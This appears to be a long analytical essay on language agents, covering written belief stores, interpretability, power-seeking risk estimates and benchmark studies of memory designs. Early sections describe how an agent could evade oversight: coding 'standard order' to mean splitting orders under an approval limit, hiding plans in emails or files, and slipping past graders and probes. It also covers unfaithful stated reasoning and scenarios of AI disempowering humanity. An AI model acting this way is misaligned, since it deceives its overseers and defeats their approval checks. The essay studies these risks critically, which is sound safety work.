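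The case is harder when the model does the translating. Suppose that reinforcement learning has led the purchasing agent's model to write "standard order" in its notes whenever it has split an order to stay under the approval limit. The connection between the phrase and that meaning is in the model's weights, not in any line of code, so the manager could discover it only by comparing the notes with many orders. That might well succeed, but the manager would have to study the agent's behaviour to interpret the notes that were meant to help predict it.

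### Where a model could keep a plan

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a language agent built on "GPT-10", a much more advanced model that has unexpectedly developed goals of its own. When someone asks the agent to organise a Valentine's Day party, the model writes a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this is unlikely for two reasons. First, the model does not know that its outputs control an agent or how the agent's program works, so it has no incentive to mislead and cannot tell which answers would steer the agent where it wants. Second, the model's weights do not change while the agent runs, so it could pursue a long-term plan only by writing information about the plan into the agent's memory, where it would not be secret.

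The claim that the model does not know it is part of an agent fit Smallville, where the program sent the model separate prompts, such as a request to rate a memory's importance, and turned the answers into actions itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagined a model that answers prompts from hundreds of thousands of users and cannot tell that a few of those prompts come from an agent.

By 2026 this is no longer a good description of the models that people use in agents. These models request actions themselves and read the results, and developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that the leading AI developers and a vast number of start-ups are focusing on agents built on language models. *Agents of Chaos* looked for failures in agents that had lasting memory, email accounts, a file system and access to the chat service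 Discord. A model that sends an email and reads the reply has plenty of evidence that its outputs affect the world.

A capable model might work this out even without such training. Another reader of the online version pointed out that an agent's prompt often lists the approaches it has already tried and why they failed. If these are the ideas the model would have tried first, it can guess that it is running in a loop. The philosophers replied to such objections that they had designs like Smallville in mind, and they accepted that some other ways of building a language agent might be no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it may not cover most of the agents now in use.

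Their point about storage holds up better. Buckner gives it some independent support in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, which says that a pure language model lacks both lasting memories and goals that it pursues consistently over the long term. A chatbot may answer an insult angrily, but if someone deletes the insult from the prompt, no trace of it remains. Buckner has models such as GPT-3 in mind and allows that the description may not fit more recent ones. Still, most agents in use today run on models whose weights stay fixed, so a plan that a model invents on Monday normally has to exist as text somewhere to affect an order on Friday.

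That text need not be in the file the manager reads. An agent with an email account and a file system can leave information in a sent message or a spreadsheet comment. In research systems that save activations between sessions, the plan could also persist in those activations. Even a sentence the manager does read may be ambiguous. "Keep individual orders small where possible" could be part of a plan to avoid the approval limit or a sensible policy on storage space.

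A more serious problem is that a model may not need to store its plan. The same reader pointed out that it can work out the plan again each time, as long as the prompts are similar enough. A model whose training inclined it to avoid approval would split an order on Monday and another on Friday without leaving itself a message in between.

The model may also have desires in the full sense. In *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to critics by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, at least one of the three takes talk of AI goals literally and cites an argument that current language models are already agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If that argument is right, a language agent would have two sets of desires, one in its file and one in its model, and readers could see only the first.

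Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest several safeguards in case the model cannot be trusted. Developers could keep using a GPT-4-level model and improve the agent's memory and tools instead. They could have GPT-4 grade each plan for how well it serves the goal and how dangerous it is, and stop the agent whenever a plan failed this check. Or they could let the agent act only when, say, ten copies of the model recommended the same plan.

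Developers have since built models well beyond GPT-4, so the first suggestion has little practical relevance now. Ten copies of a model have the same weights and would probably share any bad habit, so checking that they agree would do more to catch random mistakes than shared habits. A separate grader looks the most useful of the three because it does not depend on the model being ignorant of its role, though it can judge only what the plan contains. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also hoped that methods like the truth probe of Burns and colleagues would make deception harder, but in later tests the probe turned out to be detecting negation.

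### Plans that omit their real causes

A written plan might also omit what led the model to it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer because the prompt hinted at it, without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not much troubled by this. They noted that the researchers had planted the hints, with sentences such as "I think the answer is (B)", and said that a language agent would not receive biased prompts. They also reported that GPT-4 gave neither wrong answers nor faulty reasoning when they tried similar prompts on it.

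The first reply is hard to accept for an agent in ordinary use. A researcher who tells the purchasing agent "I think Supplier B is fine, but see what you find" has given it just such a hint, and colleagues' notes and suppliers' websites can do the same. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe their attempt with GPT-4 in a single sentence and do not say how many prompts they tried, so it is difficult to judge how strong that evidence is. Even if a model ignores a hint, this shows only that the hint did not affect it, not that its reasoning is faithful.

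The same difficulty arises in their most extreme example. A language agent running a seabed-mining submersible, out of contact with anyone, comes across an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining harms. They admit that the agent might keep mining, though they think a human might too. They still expect the agent to be interpretable, because it would write out reasoning to justify its choices. But that reasoning may not be what led to the choices, as the "sugar cube" answer to the coffee riddle showed.

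### From 10 per cent to 0.05 per cent

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on their argument, starting from estimates by Carlsmith (2021) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* They take four of Carlsmith's propositions, each with a probability that assumes AGI exists and the propositions before it are true. Multiplying the four gives the chance that people lose control of AGI with catastrophic results:

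0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1

They argue that language agents should lower the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second moderately. To illustrate, they first divide by ten for a very substantial reduction and by two for a moderate one, then repeat the calculation with reductions of only 50 and 25 per cent.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Larger reductions | Smaller reductions |
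|---|---|---|---|
| It is much harder to build AGI that is unlikely to seek power than AGI that performs similarly without this safeguard | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
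| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The larger reductions would make a catastrophe 200 times less likely, and the smaller ones about five times less likely. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise the effect as a reduction of roughly one order of magnitude, which would leave the risk at about 1 per cent. They present the figures as illustrations and say they find it hard to assign precise probabilities.

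The first proposition's probability falls because of the claim that people can state goals in English and the agent will pursue what they meant. The second falls for much the same reason, and because of written limits such as "Do not harm humans". The third falls because people, or AI systems less capable than an AGI, could read an agent's plans and shut it down, and it is the only one of the three reductions that depends on inspection. If reading did not help and the third probability stayed at 0.4, the total would be about 0.5 per cent with the larger reductions and 3.7 per cent with the smaller ones. If reading helped but written goals made AGI no easier to align, the totals would be about 1 and 4.9 per cent.

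The tenfold reduction in the third figure might be reasonable for language agents in general but too large for the ones that have gone wrong. The figure is the chance that power-seeking gets out of hand, given that safe AGI has proved much harder to build and that some systems have begun to seek power. Under those conditions, written goals have probably failed to control at least some agents, and those agents' files are a poor guide to what they will do. Some reduction is still justified, because reading the files could catch an agent that openly seeks power as a means to a goal someone gave it, such as winning an election. The weaker figure of 0.2 seems easier to defend than 0.04.

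The estimates also assume that AGI will almost certainly be a language agent. If there is a one in ten chance that it takes some other form, and Carlsmith's 10 per cent applies in that case, this possibility alone adds about 1 percentage point of risk, twenty times the lower estimate. To keep the total at 0.05 per cent, the chance of another form could be no more than about one in two hundred, even if language agents carried no risk.

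Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to spread because they would be more capable and easier to use, because people prefer systems they can understand, and because their safety would attract investment. They were right that developers would build agents around language models. They also foresaw that such agents might struggle with tasks that take practice, and suggested adding separate modules, trained by reinforcement learning, for narrow tasks. Developers have instead applied reinforcement learning to the language model itself, so the agents that spread are not quite the kind that the safety estimates cover.

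### Misuse

In the main published criticism, *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) accepts that language agents may well be easier to align and to read, but argues that this is dangerous because whatever makes it easier to give an AI system good goals also makes it easier to give it harmful ones. Armies, governments and criminals have strong incentives to do so, and they face fewer delays than a hospital that wants approval for a diagnostic tool. Yum doubts that anyone could restrict language agents to responsible users, since hackers steal software and people who seem trustworthy may not be. Yum thinks language agents would probably do more harm than good, because some harms, such as the release of an engineered bioweapon, may be irreversible.

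In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini replies that the original paper was about loss of control and explicitly set deliberate misuse aside. He agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that reducing one danger may increase the other, but he objects to Yum's comparison. Many of the outcomes on Yum's list, such as mass surveillance and better cancer detection, would come from progress in computer vision and language models whether or not anyone built language agents, so the comparison should include only the difference that language agents make. The list also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to make less likely. Yum argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when an image generator merges two photographs, but Kirk-Giannini points out that the worry is about far more capable systems that competently pursue unintended goals.

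Kirk-Giannini is right about the comparison, but he does not show that one risk falls by more than the other rises. The case for a large reduction also depends on the doubtful assumptions behind the estimates.

Yum suggests that an organisation that wanted to develop a bioweapon with AI might hesitate for fear of the system's mistakes, but might go ahead if it thought it could read the system's thoughts, even if that did not make the work any safer. People who intend no harm could become overconfident for the same reason. The laboratory's manager, for example, could approve orders without checking them because the agent's notes look sensible.

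## How belief stores in natural language are built and updated

The Smallville program ranked memories by recency, importance and relevance, none of which measures how likely a memory is to be true. A store of beliefs needs a record of confidence in each entry, and a way to revise it when new evidence arrives or two entries conflict. Researchers have tried several designs, which differ mainly in whether a language model or ordinary code does the revising.

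### BeliefBank

In *BeliefBank* (2021), an early design without an agent, Kassner and colleagues added a memory of sentences to a question-answering language model to make its answers more consistent, without changing the model itself. An earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), explains the method. The program stores the model's answers as sentences, each with a confidence. A constraint solver, which searches for a set of answers that fits a list of rules, then flips answers that clash badly with the others. The program can also ask the model a question again with related beliefs in the prompt, to try to get a better answer.

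In an invented example of how a solver can settle a conflict, a model's answers include "A robin is a bird" (confidence 0.9) and "A robin has gills" (0.6), and the solver has a rule, with a weight of 0.8, that birds do not have gills. The penalty for rejecting an answer is its confidence, and the penalty for breaking the rule is its weight. The solver picks the smallest penalty, 0.6, and marks "A robin has gills" as false. If someone later asks how robins breathe, the program can put "A robin is a bird" in the prompt.

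The same arithmetic can make a right answer wrong. If the model has answered that a penguin is a bird (0.9) and that it cannot fly (0.6), and the rule is that birds can fly (0.8), the solver concludes that penguins fly. A solver helps a store meet Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, but the store's accuracy depends on rules that someone has to supply. Facts about robins also stay the same between questions, whereas an agent has to update its beliefs as the world changes.

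### Working out an update

The standard mathematical model of an agent that sees only part of its world is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see directly. Its belief state is the probability of each possible state, given the history h of everything it has done and observed:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

In theory, an agent with the right belief state can choose its actions as well as one that remembers the entire history. This is why many designers of language agents want to replace a long log with a short statement of what the agent believes.

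Suppose the purchasing agent considers only two states: Supplier B is reliable or it is unreliable. Before any deliveries, the probability that B is unreliable is 0.2. An unreliable supplier delivers late with probability 0.6, and a reliable one with probability 0.1. After one late delivery, Bayes' rule gives

P(unreliable | late) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

A second late delivery starts from 0.6 and gives 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9.

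| Deliveries so far | Probability that B is unreliable | Probability that the next delivery is late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| One late | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Two late | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Two late, then one on time | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Now suppose the file contains only "Supplier B may be unreliable". That sentence fits both 0.6 and 0.9, but the right order can depend on which is correct. If B is £100 cheaper than A, a late delivery wastes £200 of work, and A is never late, then the expected loss from B's delays is £80 at 0.6 (after one late delivery) and £110 at 0.9 (after two). The agent should order from B in the first case and from A in the second. The agent also needs the figure for its next update, because an on-time delivery should lower 0.6 to 0.4 but 0.9 only to 0.8. If it has kept only "may be unreliable", it cannot tell which applies.

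The original line, "Supplier B's last two deliveries were late", is better than 0.9 alone because it preserves the evidence, and anyone who has the other figures can recover 0.9 from it. Words can also record what the formula leaves out. If one port strike delayed both deliveries, they are hardly separate pieces of evidence and 0.9 is too high. A reader could correct for this from a note about the strike, but not from the number alone.

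### ABBEL

The simplest way to keep a belief state in words is to have the model write a summary and rewrite it after every step. This is the approach of Lidayan and colleagues in *ABBEL* (2025). Their program begins with a sentence stating that the game has just started and that there are no beliefs yet. It then calls the model twice per turn:

a ~ π(· | p_I, b, p_a)

b′ ~ π(· | p_I, b, a, o, p_b)

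In the first call the model π reads the instructions p_I, the current belief b and a request for an action p_a, and chooses the action a. The game returns an observation o. In the second call the model reads the old belief, the action, the observation and a request p_b to update the belief, and writes the new belief b′. The next turn starts from b′ alone.

One demonstration uses DeepSeek's R1 model to play Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. After the guess CRANE, for example, the belief might read, "The third letter is A. The word does not contain C, R, N or E." The agent then no longer needs the guess or the game's reply. But if the model leaves out the N when it rewrites the belief, the agent loses that fact for good and may waste a turn on a word that contains an N.

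This bottleneck is useful to an inspector because everything the model receives from earlier turns is in one short text. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that ABBEL and similar designs are limited because they emphasise a single summary of the current state and do not explicitly preserve uncertainty over alternatives. The model may express uncertainty in the summary, for example by writing "probably", but the program doesn't require it to.

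### Agent-BRACE

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes the uncertainty explicit and divides the work between two models. A belief model reads the goal, the previous beliefs and the latest observation, then writes an updated list of short claims, each with one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. A policy model chooses the next action from the goal, the list and the latest observation, without the earlier history. In the purchasing example, "Supplier B is unreliable" might carry the label "possible" after one late delivery and "probable" after two. The labels are less exact than 0.6 and 0.9, but they distinguish the two cases.

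Both models started as copies of the same small open model. Singh and colleagues taught the belief model its format with examples from GPT 5.4 mini, then trained the two models together by reinforcement learning. The policy model received a reward of 1 if the agent completed its task and 0 if it did not. The belief model's reward was

R = r_format × ¼ (r_tracking + r_correctness + r_diversity + r_success)

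An output in the wrong format scores zero overall. A larger model assigns the tracking and correctness scores. Tracking measures whether the new beliefs follow logically from the old ones and the observation, and correctness measures whether the claims and their labels fit the actual state of the game. The diversity score rises as the belief model uses more of the seven labels, and the success score gives the belief model some of the credit when the agent completes the task.

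This reward would be harder to use outside a game. The correctness score requires a judge who knows the true state, and nobody at the laboratory knows for certain whether Supplier B is unreliable. The diversity score discourages the model from calling everything "confirmed", but it rewards a spread of labels even when the evidence for every claim is equally strong, which could teach the model to express unfounded doubts.

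Singh and colleagues tested the agent in TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. They trained it only on Quest, in which it explores rooms and solves tasks, but also tested it on Treasure, in which it finds an object in a maze, and Cooking, in which it finds and cooks food. Training games lasted up to 15 turns and test games up to 100. The table gives the average percentage of games the agent completed.

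| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 4.7 | 65.3 |
| MEM1, which keeps a compact rewritten memory | 37.3 | 45.0 |
| PABU, which tracks progress and keeps selected past steps | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| Model trained to output actions directly | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 79.3 |

Agent-BRACE's large lead over MEM1 suggests that the form of the summary matters, though the methods differ in other ways. But on Cooking with Qwen3-4B, Agent-BRACE completed 69.0 per cent of games, fewer than the model trained to act directly (75.5 per cent) and the original model (69.5 per cent).

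The labels became more accurate as evidence accumulated. Their Brier score, for which lower is better, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over a game, and the share of claims marked "confirmed" rose from 21 to 52 per cent. But under the form of the Brier score given earlier, assigning a probability of one half to every claim scores 0.25, so unless Singh and colleagues use a different form, the labels were still less accurate than that at the end of a game. An agent can evidently act better with such labels than without them, but a person would need to check them before relying on them as probabilities.

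### BeliefMem

A store that lasts from one session to the next can also entrench its own mistakes, which *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls self-reinforcing error. In the paper's example, an agent's calls to an online service time out a few times, perhaps because of a temporary limit on requests. The agent stores "API X failed", stops using the service, and so never finds out that it works again. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake. Once its file contains "Supplier B is unreliable", it stops ordering from B, so it never receives an on-time delivery that could contradict the line.

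Their system, BeliefMem, stores competing conclusions about the same subject, each with its own confidence, and gives the agent all of them when the subject comes up. The file might contain both "Supplier B is unreliable" and "Supplier B had a temporary problem". When new evidence supports a conclusion, the language model estimates its strength Δ, between 0 and 1, and the program applies what is known as a noisy-OR rule:

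p_new = min(1 − (1 − p_old)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

The cap of 0.99 prevents any conclusion from becoming certain. The program keeps the confidence of a new conclusion between 0.7 and 0.9. If the model gives each late delivery a strength of 0.7, the confidence that B is unreliable is 0.7 after the first and 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91 after the second.

These figures happen to be close to the Bayesian ones, but the rule differs greatly from Bayes' rule when the evidence changes direction. If the model takes an on-time delivery as support for "Supplier B is reliable", the program adds that conclusion with a confidence of at least 0.7 and cuts the confidence in "Supplier B is unreliable" to 0.25, however much evidence there was for it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is unreliable should still be 0.8. Liao and colleagues state in an appendix that the stored values are confidence scores for ranking and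 updating, not calibrated probabilities, but a manager who found "0.91" in the file could easily mistake it for a calibrated probability.

BeliefMem nevertheless outperformed competing methods in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. An agent built on Qwen3-Next-80B completed 58.7 per cent of tasks with all of its memories and 59.9 per cent with half of them. The best of the competing methods reached 54.0 per cent, and an agent without memory reached 22.4 per cent. When Liao and colleagues replaced each set of competing conclusions with a single fixed one, the success rate fell to 28.7 per cent.

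The lead was smaller on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem scored 42.4 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. The developers of Mem0, a rival system, report 41.0, but Liao and colleagues got 35.2 when they ran Mem0 themselves.

They also planted false conclusions in the agent's memory to see whether later evidence would correct them. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as the version with fixed conclusions. The sharp cut to 0.25 overreacts to a single on-time delivery, but it probably helps here because it quickly removes a confident falsehood. Whether fast correction outweighs the overreaction depends on whether a store's errors are mostly firm mistakes or mostly random noise.

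### Memory compared with belief

An agent with explicit beliefs usually also has a better record of what it has seen, so improved performance might come from the record alone. Kumar and colleagues tested this. In their design, ordinary code maintains the beliefs and the agent asks about them in words. When the agent asks where the spray bottle is, it receives a list such as "cabinet 1 (0.14), cabinet 2 (0.14)". If the bottle is equally likely to be in any of seven places and the agent finds one empty, the code sets that place's probability to zero and raises each of the others to 0.17.

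The memory-only version answered every question about what the agent had already seen, but when asked about an object the agent had not yet found, it reported only that the agent had not observed it. Kumar and colleagues compared the two versions on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a game of elementary science experiments, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Memory helped in some settings, and the version with beliefs consistently did better than the memory-only version.

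They then tested whether adding probabilities to a list of possible places helped the agents. All possible places are equally likely in the standard game, so they changed it to make some much more likely than others. With seven places, their formula would put the object in the most likely one 46 per cent of the time. Agents given only the list eventually completed about as many tasks as agents also given the probabilities, but they took longer. Similarly, knowing that Supplier B "may be unreliable" can be enough for someone who has time to find out more, but someone who has to order today could choose badly without more detail.

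The comparison with memory is imperfect because the beliefs included the game's rules about where each kind of object can start, which the memory-only version lacked. In one task, the agent had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without access to the beliefs, Sonnet 4.6 ran out of moves while searching places where the game never puts eggs. With access, it received a list of possible places and eventually found the egg. So some of the benefit came from extra facts about the game rather than from tracking uncertainty. Kumar and colleagues wrote the belief models by hand for each game, and say that their results do not show how an agent could learn accurate beliefs for itself.

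Sonnet 4.6 completed most tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld without written beliefs, and adding them made it only slightly more efficient. They helped it substantially in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent sees only what is in front of it. If capable models can keep track of simple situations without a written store, developers will have less reason to provide one for routine work, even if one would help an overseer.

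### Checking beliefs before storing them

Language models make mistakes when they update their own beliefs. Like BeliefBank, *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep those beliefs consistent. Its system, PoS, stores objects, their states and the relations between them, with a source and a confidence for each state and relation. It also lists what the agent still needs to find out and do. Before an update takes effect, a checker called the Belief Sentinel looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for claims that conflict with the evidence. The agent then revises the update. A separate procedure detects when the agent has stopped making progress and steers it towards a different kind of action.

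With Qwen3.7-Plus, the system completed 88.8 per cent of the household tasks in ALFWorld with the consistency check and 73.9 per cent without it, while an agent that read its full history completed 62.7 per cent. On RCA-100, which tests how well agents diagnose failures in software services, the system scored 38.8 per cent with the check and 31.1 per cent without it, while the full-history agent scored 24.3 per cent. GLM-5.3, a stronger model, gained less on ALFWorld, going from 93.3 to 97.0 per cent.

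These results are a good reason to check beliefs as well as write them down, but checking uses many tokens. On RCA-100, the system used about five times as many as the agent with the full history. Unlike BeliefBank's solver, the checker can look for contradictions that no rule describes. But it runs on the same model as the agent, so it may make the same error that produced them.

### A numerical alternative

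Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, leave all the updating to code. Their engine keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it with the rule

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts how the state may have changed since the last step, and Z then weights each state by how well it explains the new observation. The engine scales the results to add up to 1 and passes them to the language model, which does not receive the history. The supplier calculation is a small example of this without the prediction step. If an unreliable supplier had a one in ten chance of improving each month and reliable ones stayed reliable, a month without deliveries would lower the probability that the supplier is unreliable from 0.9 to 0.81. A belief written in a memory file would not weaken over time in this way unless someone programmed it to.

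Chattopadhayay and Halder compared the engine with a natural-language tracker, an agent that writes and rewrites its beliefs in free text, much as ABBEL's does. Their first test was a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, opening the other loses 100, and listening loses 1. Listening indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. In 40 games with GPT-4o, the agent with the engine succeeded 38 times and the tracker 32 times, the same as an agent with no stored beliefs.

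In every game, the tracker opened a door on its first turn, relying on a single signal that was 85 per cent accurate. This loses 6.5 points on average (0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5). Two signals that agree raise the probability of choosing correctly to 0.97 and the expected score to about +6.7 points. The agent with the engine listened 1.45 times on average before it chose a door.

This is weak evidence against keeping beliefs in words. The tracker never waited for a second signal, so the games do not show how well it would have updated its beliefs. The engine scored 3.1 on average and the tracker −12.0, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. Chattopadhayay and Halder write that the engine's interval excludes zero, but the interval they report, −4.4 to 8.2, includes it.

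In the second test, the agents attacked a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure. The tracker had the higher average score, 7.9 against −2.8, but the difference was well within the margin of error. The engine made the agent more consistent: it was less likely to act differently after two histories that support the same beliefs. Chattopadhayay and Halder also designed a version in which the model would receive the engine's probabilities in words. This would have separated the effect of the wording from that of the arithmetic, but they did not run it because they had the budget for only part of their plan.

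The engine's main limitation is that someone has to list every possible state in advance and supply the probabilities that connect those states to observations. Six machines with two conditions each give 64 states, and thirty would give more than a billion. At the laboratory, a colleague might note that Supplier B has hired the person who used to run A's warehouse. That sentence can go straight into a memory file, but an engine whose only categories are "reliable" and "unreliable" cannot record it. It seems best to store the few quantities that matter often and have plenty of data as numbers, and everything else as text.

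### Scientist AI

Researchers have built and tested all of these systems, mostly in games and mainly to make agents perform better. Scientist AI, by contrast, is a safety proposal that computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Scientist AI's central component would predict and explain the world without pursuing goals in it. LawZero, the organisation developing the idea, describes a predictor trained only to estimate probabilities.

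Users would ask the predictor for the probability that a sentence is true. An ordinary language model is a poor source of such probabilities because its training text mixes facts with whatever people write. Bengio and his colleagues would therefore rewrite the training data so that "someone wrote X" and "X is true" have different forms. The predictor would then look for underlying facts that best explain both the verified facts and what people have said, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with Bengio.

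If Supplier B promises punctual delivery on its website, for example, the data would contain "Supplier B's website states that B delivers on time". Whether B delivers on time would remain an open question with its own probability. Suppose that every reliable supplier makes this promise and 95 per cent of unreliable ones do too. Reading the promise should then lower the probability that B is unreliable only from 0.2 to about 0.19. A memory file that contained just "Supplier B delivers on time" would not record where the claim came from.

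The other main part of the design is consequence invariance, which means that training gives the predictor no feedback about the consequences of its predictions. If the laboratory avoids B whenever the predictor forecasts a delay, training should not reward the predictor for causing the laboratory to avoid B. LawZero also describes a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator to check it.

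Bengio and his colleagues have published a formal argument that a predictor of this kind, trained to approximate Bayesian probabilities, could honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claimed that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. He does not claim to have fully solved eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a person would expect to hear.

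Designers of ordinary memory files could already benefit from separating claims from facts. The safety argument also assumes that training produces a predictor close enough to the Bayesian ideal, which only experiments on a trained system could establish.

### Language-mediated active inference

*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) focuses on separating beliefs from preferences. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent keeps a model of the world and acts to reduce the mismatch between the model and what it observes. Programmers usually write such agents as four tables of numbers that describe how states produce observations, how actions change states, what the agent prefers and what it believes at the start. Wen proposes replacing the tables with sentences written by a language model. The purchasing agent would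 keep "Supplier B is probably unreliable" among its beliefs and "Reagents should arrive before the experiment" among its preferences, so a manager could correct the belief without changing the goal. Where there are several agents, higher-level agents would pass preferences down to lower-level ones, starting from human values.

An active inference agent updates its beliefs by minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

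F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q[ln P(o | s)]

P is the old belief and Q is the new one. The first term grows as Q moves away from P, and the second grows as the observation o becomes more surprising under Q. After one late delivery from Supplier B, leaving the probability at 0.2 gives a free energy of about 1.94. Raising it to 0.6 gives the minimum, about 1.61, so the method agrees with Bayes' rule when beliefs are expressed as numbers.

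The formula can't be calculated with sentences, so Wen would have the language model interpret two mathematically equivalent versions of it in words, and repeat the analysis until the interpretations agree. Agreement would show that the model is consistent, but the model could still have misjudged the evidence in the same way both times. Beliefs and preferences may also be harder to separate in practice than in theory. One of Wen's example preferences is for simple solutions "with 95% confidence", which includes a degree of belief in a statement of what the agent wants. Wen proposes experiments on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, to test the framework's safety properties, but reports no results.

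## Whether written beliefs govern what the agent does

A manager who corrects the purchasing agent's file is relying on causal use, the degree to which changing a stored sentence changes what the agent does in the way its content implies. Anyone who can edit the file and rerun the agent can measure it. The tester keeps the model, the instructions, the request, the prices and all the other notes the same, changes one sentence, and compares how often the agent chooses each action:

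causal use = P(a | m′, everything else fixed) − P(a | m, everything else fixed)

Here m is the original sentence, m′ is its replacement, and a is an action that m′ should make more likely. The tester needs many runs because the model's output is partly random. The test in effect applies Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition to text.

In a hypothetical example, a manager changes a line in the agent's notes from "Supplier B's last two deliveries were late" to "Supplier B's last two deliveries were on time". If the agent chooses B in 20 of 100 runs with the original line and 70 of 100 with the new one, causal use (the difference between the two rates) is 0.5, and the note clearly affects the agent's choice. If the count rises only from 62 to 65, causal use is 0.03, and the note seems to have little effect. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error is about 0.13 either way, so the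 second result is consistent with either no effect or a modest one.

A low figure does not always mean that the agent ignores the note. If B costs half as much as A, the agent may order from B whichever version of the note it reads, even though the note would determine its choice when prices are close. The type of edit also matters. Deleting the line shows whether the agent behaves differently without it, while reversing it shows whether the agent responds to its meaning. A paraphrase should make no difference, and if it does, the agent is reacting to the wording.

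### Examples and advice

The largest study of this kind, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns notes on how to do a task, not notes of fact. It examined agents that improve by storing and rereading past experience while the model's weights stay fixed. The stored experience can be raw, meaning a step-by-step record of an earlier task, or condensed, meaning advice that a model has distilled from such records, such as looking up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

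Zhao and colleagues tested four agent frameworks. ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet give an agent both kinds of experience, ReasoningBank gives it only advice, and G-Memory gives both kinds to a team of agents. The setup section lists ten models (13 according to the abstract), from small versions of Qwen3 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The nine benchmarks cover factual questions, mathematics, household tasks and websites.

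The researchers altered the records by emptying them but keeping the headings, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. They altered the advice by emptying it, corrupting key words, or replacing it with irrelevant remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" or with strings of symbols. They then compared success rates. The table shows some results for G-Memory with Qwen3-235B on the household tasks of ALFWorld.

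| Change to the memory | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4 |
| Curated examples replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 |
| Records of the agents' own runs emptied | 71.6 |
| Advice replaced with symbols | 77.6 |

On a benchmark of 134 tasks, the team solved 41 fewer tasks with the irrelevant examples and one fewer with the symbols. GPT-5.2's score fell from 75.4 to 47.0 per cent when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the steps in the agents' own records. Changes to the advice had little effect on most models. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 with the original advice and between 47 and 56 with the altered versions. Larger versions of Qwen3 did better overall but did not respond more to the advice.

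ReasoningBank's agents have advice in their prompts but no examples. Removing the advice lowered their success on all four kinds of website task, but corrupting it or replacing it with symbols did little harm and sometimes helped. The agents apparently benefited from having a block of advice in the prompt without depending much on its content. These results count against the explanation that detailed examples crowd out the advice.

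One of three explanations Zhao and colleagues offer is that the advice is often too vague or does not fit the task. They examined cases in which an agent succeeded without advice but failed with it. For Qwen3-32B, between 62 and 79 per cent of these failures, depending on the website, came from advice that distracted the agent from its goal. In one case, a customer asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. An agent without advice opened the order and correctly answered $365.42, while an agent with advice recalled a tip not to open an order when the total was already visible and answered $2,126.32.

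Another explanation is that this part of the prompt has little influence on models. Zhao and colleagues estimated each part's influence by measuring how much small changes to it affected the output. In Qwen3 models of five sizes, the advice had little influence at any layer, the examples had moderate influence, and the record of the current task dominated the later layers. The last explanation is that models can answer many factual questions from their weights alone. On one benchmark of such questions, Qwen3-32B scored 62 with its memory intact and between 63 and 65 after every kind of interference with it, including changes to the raw records.

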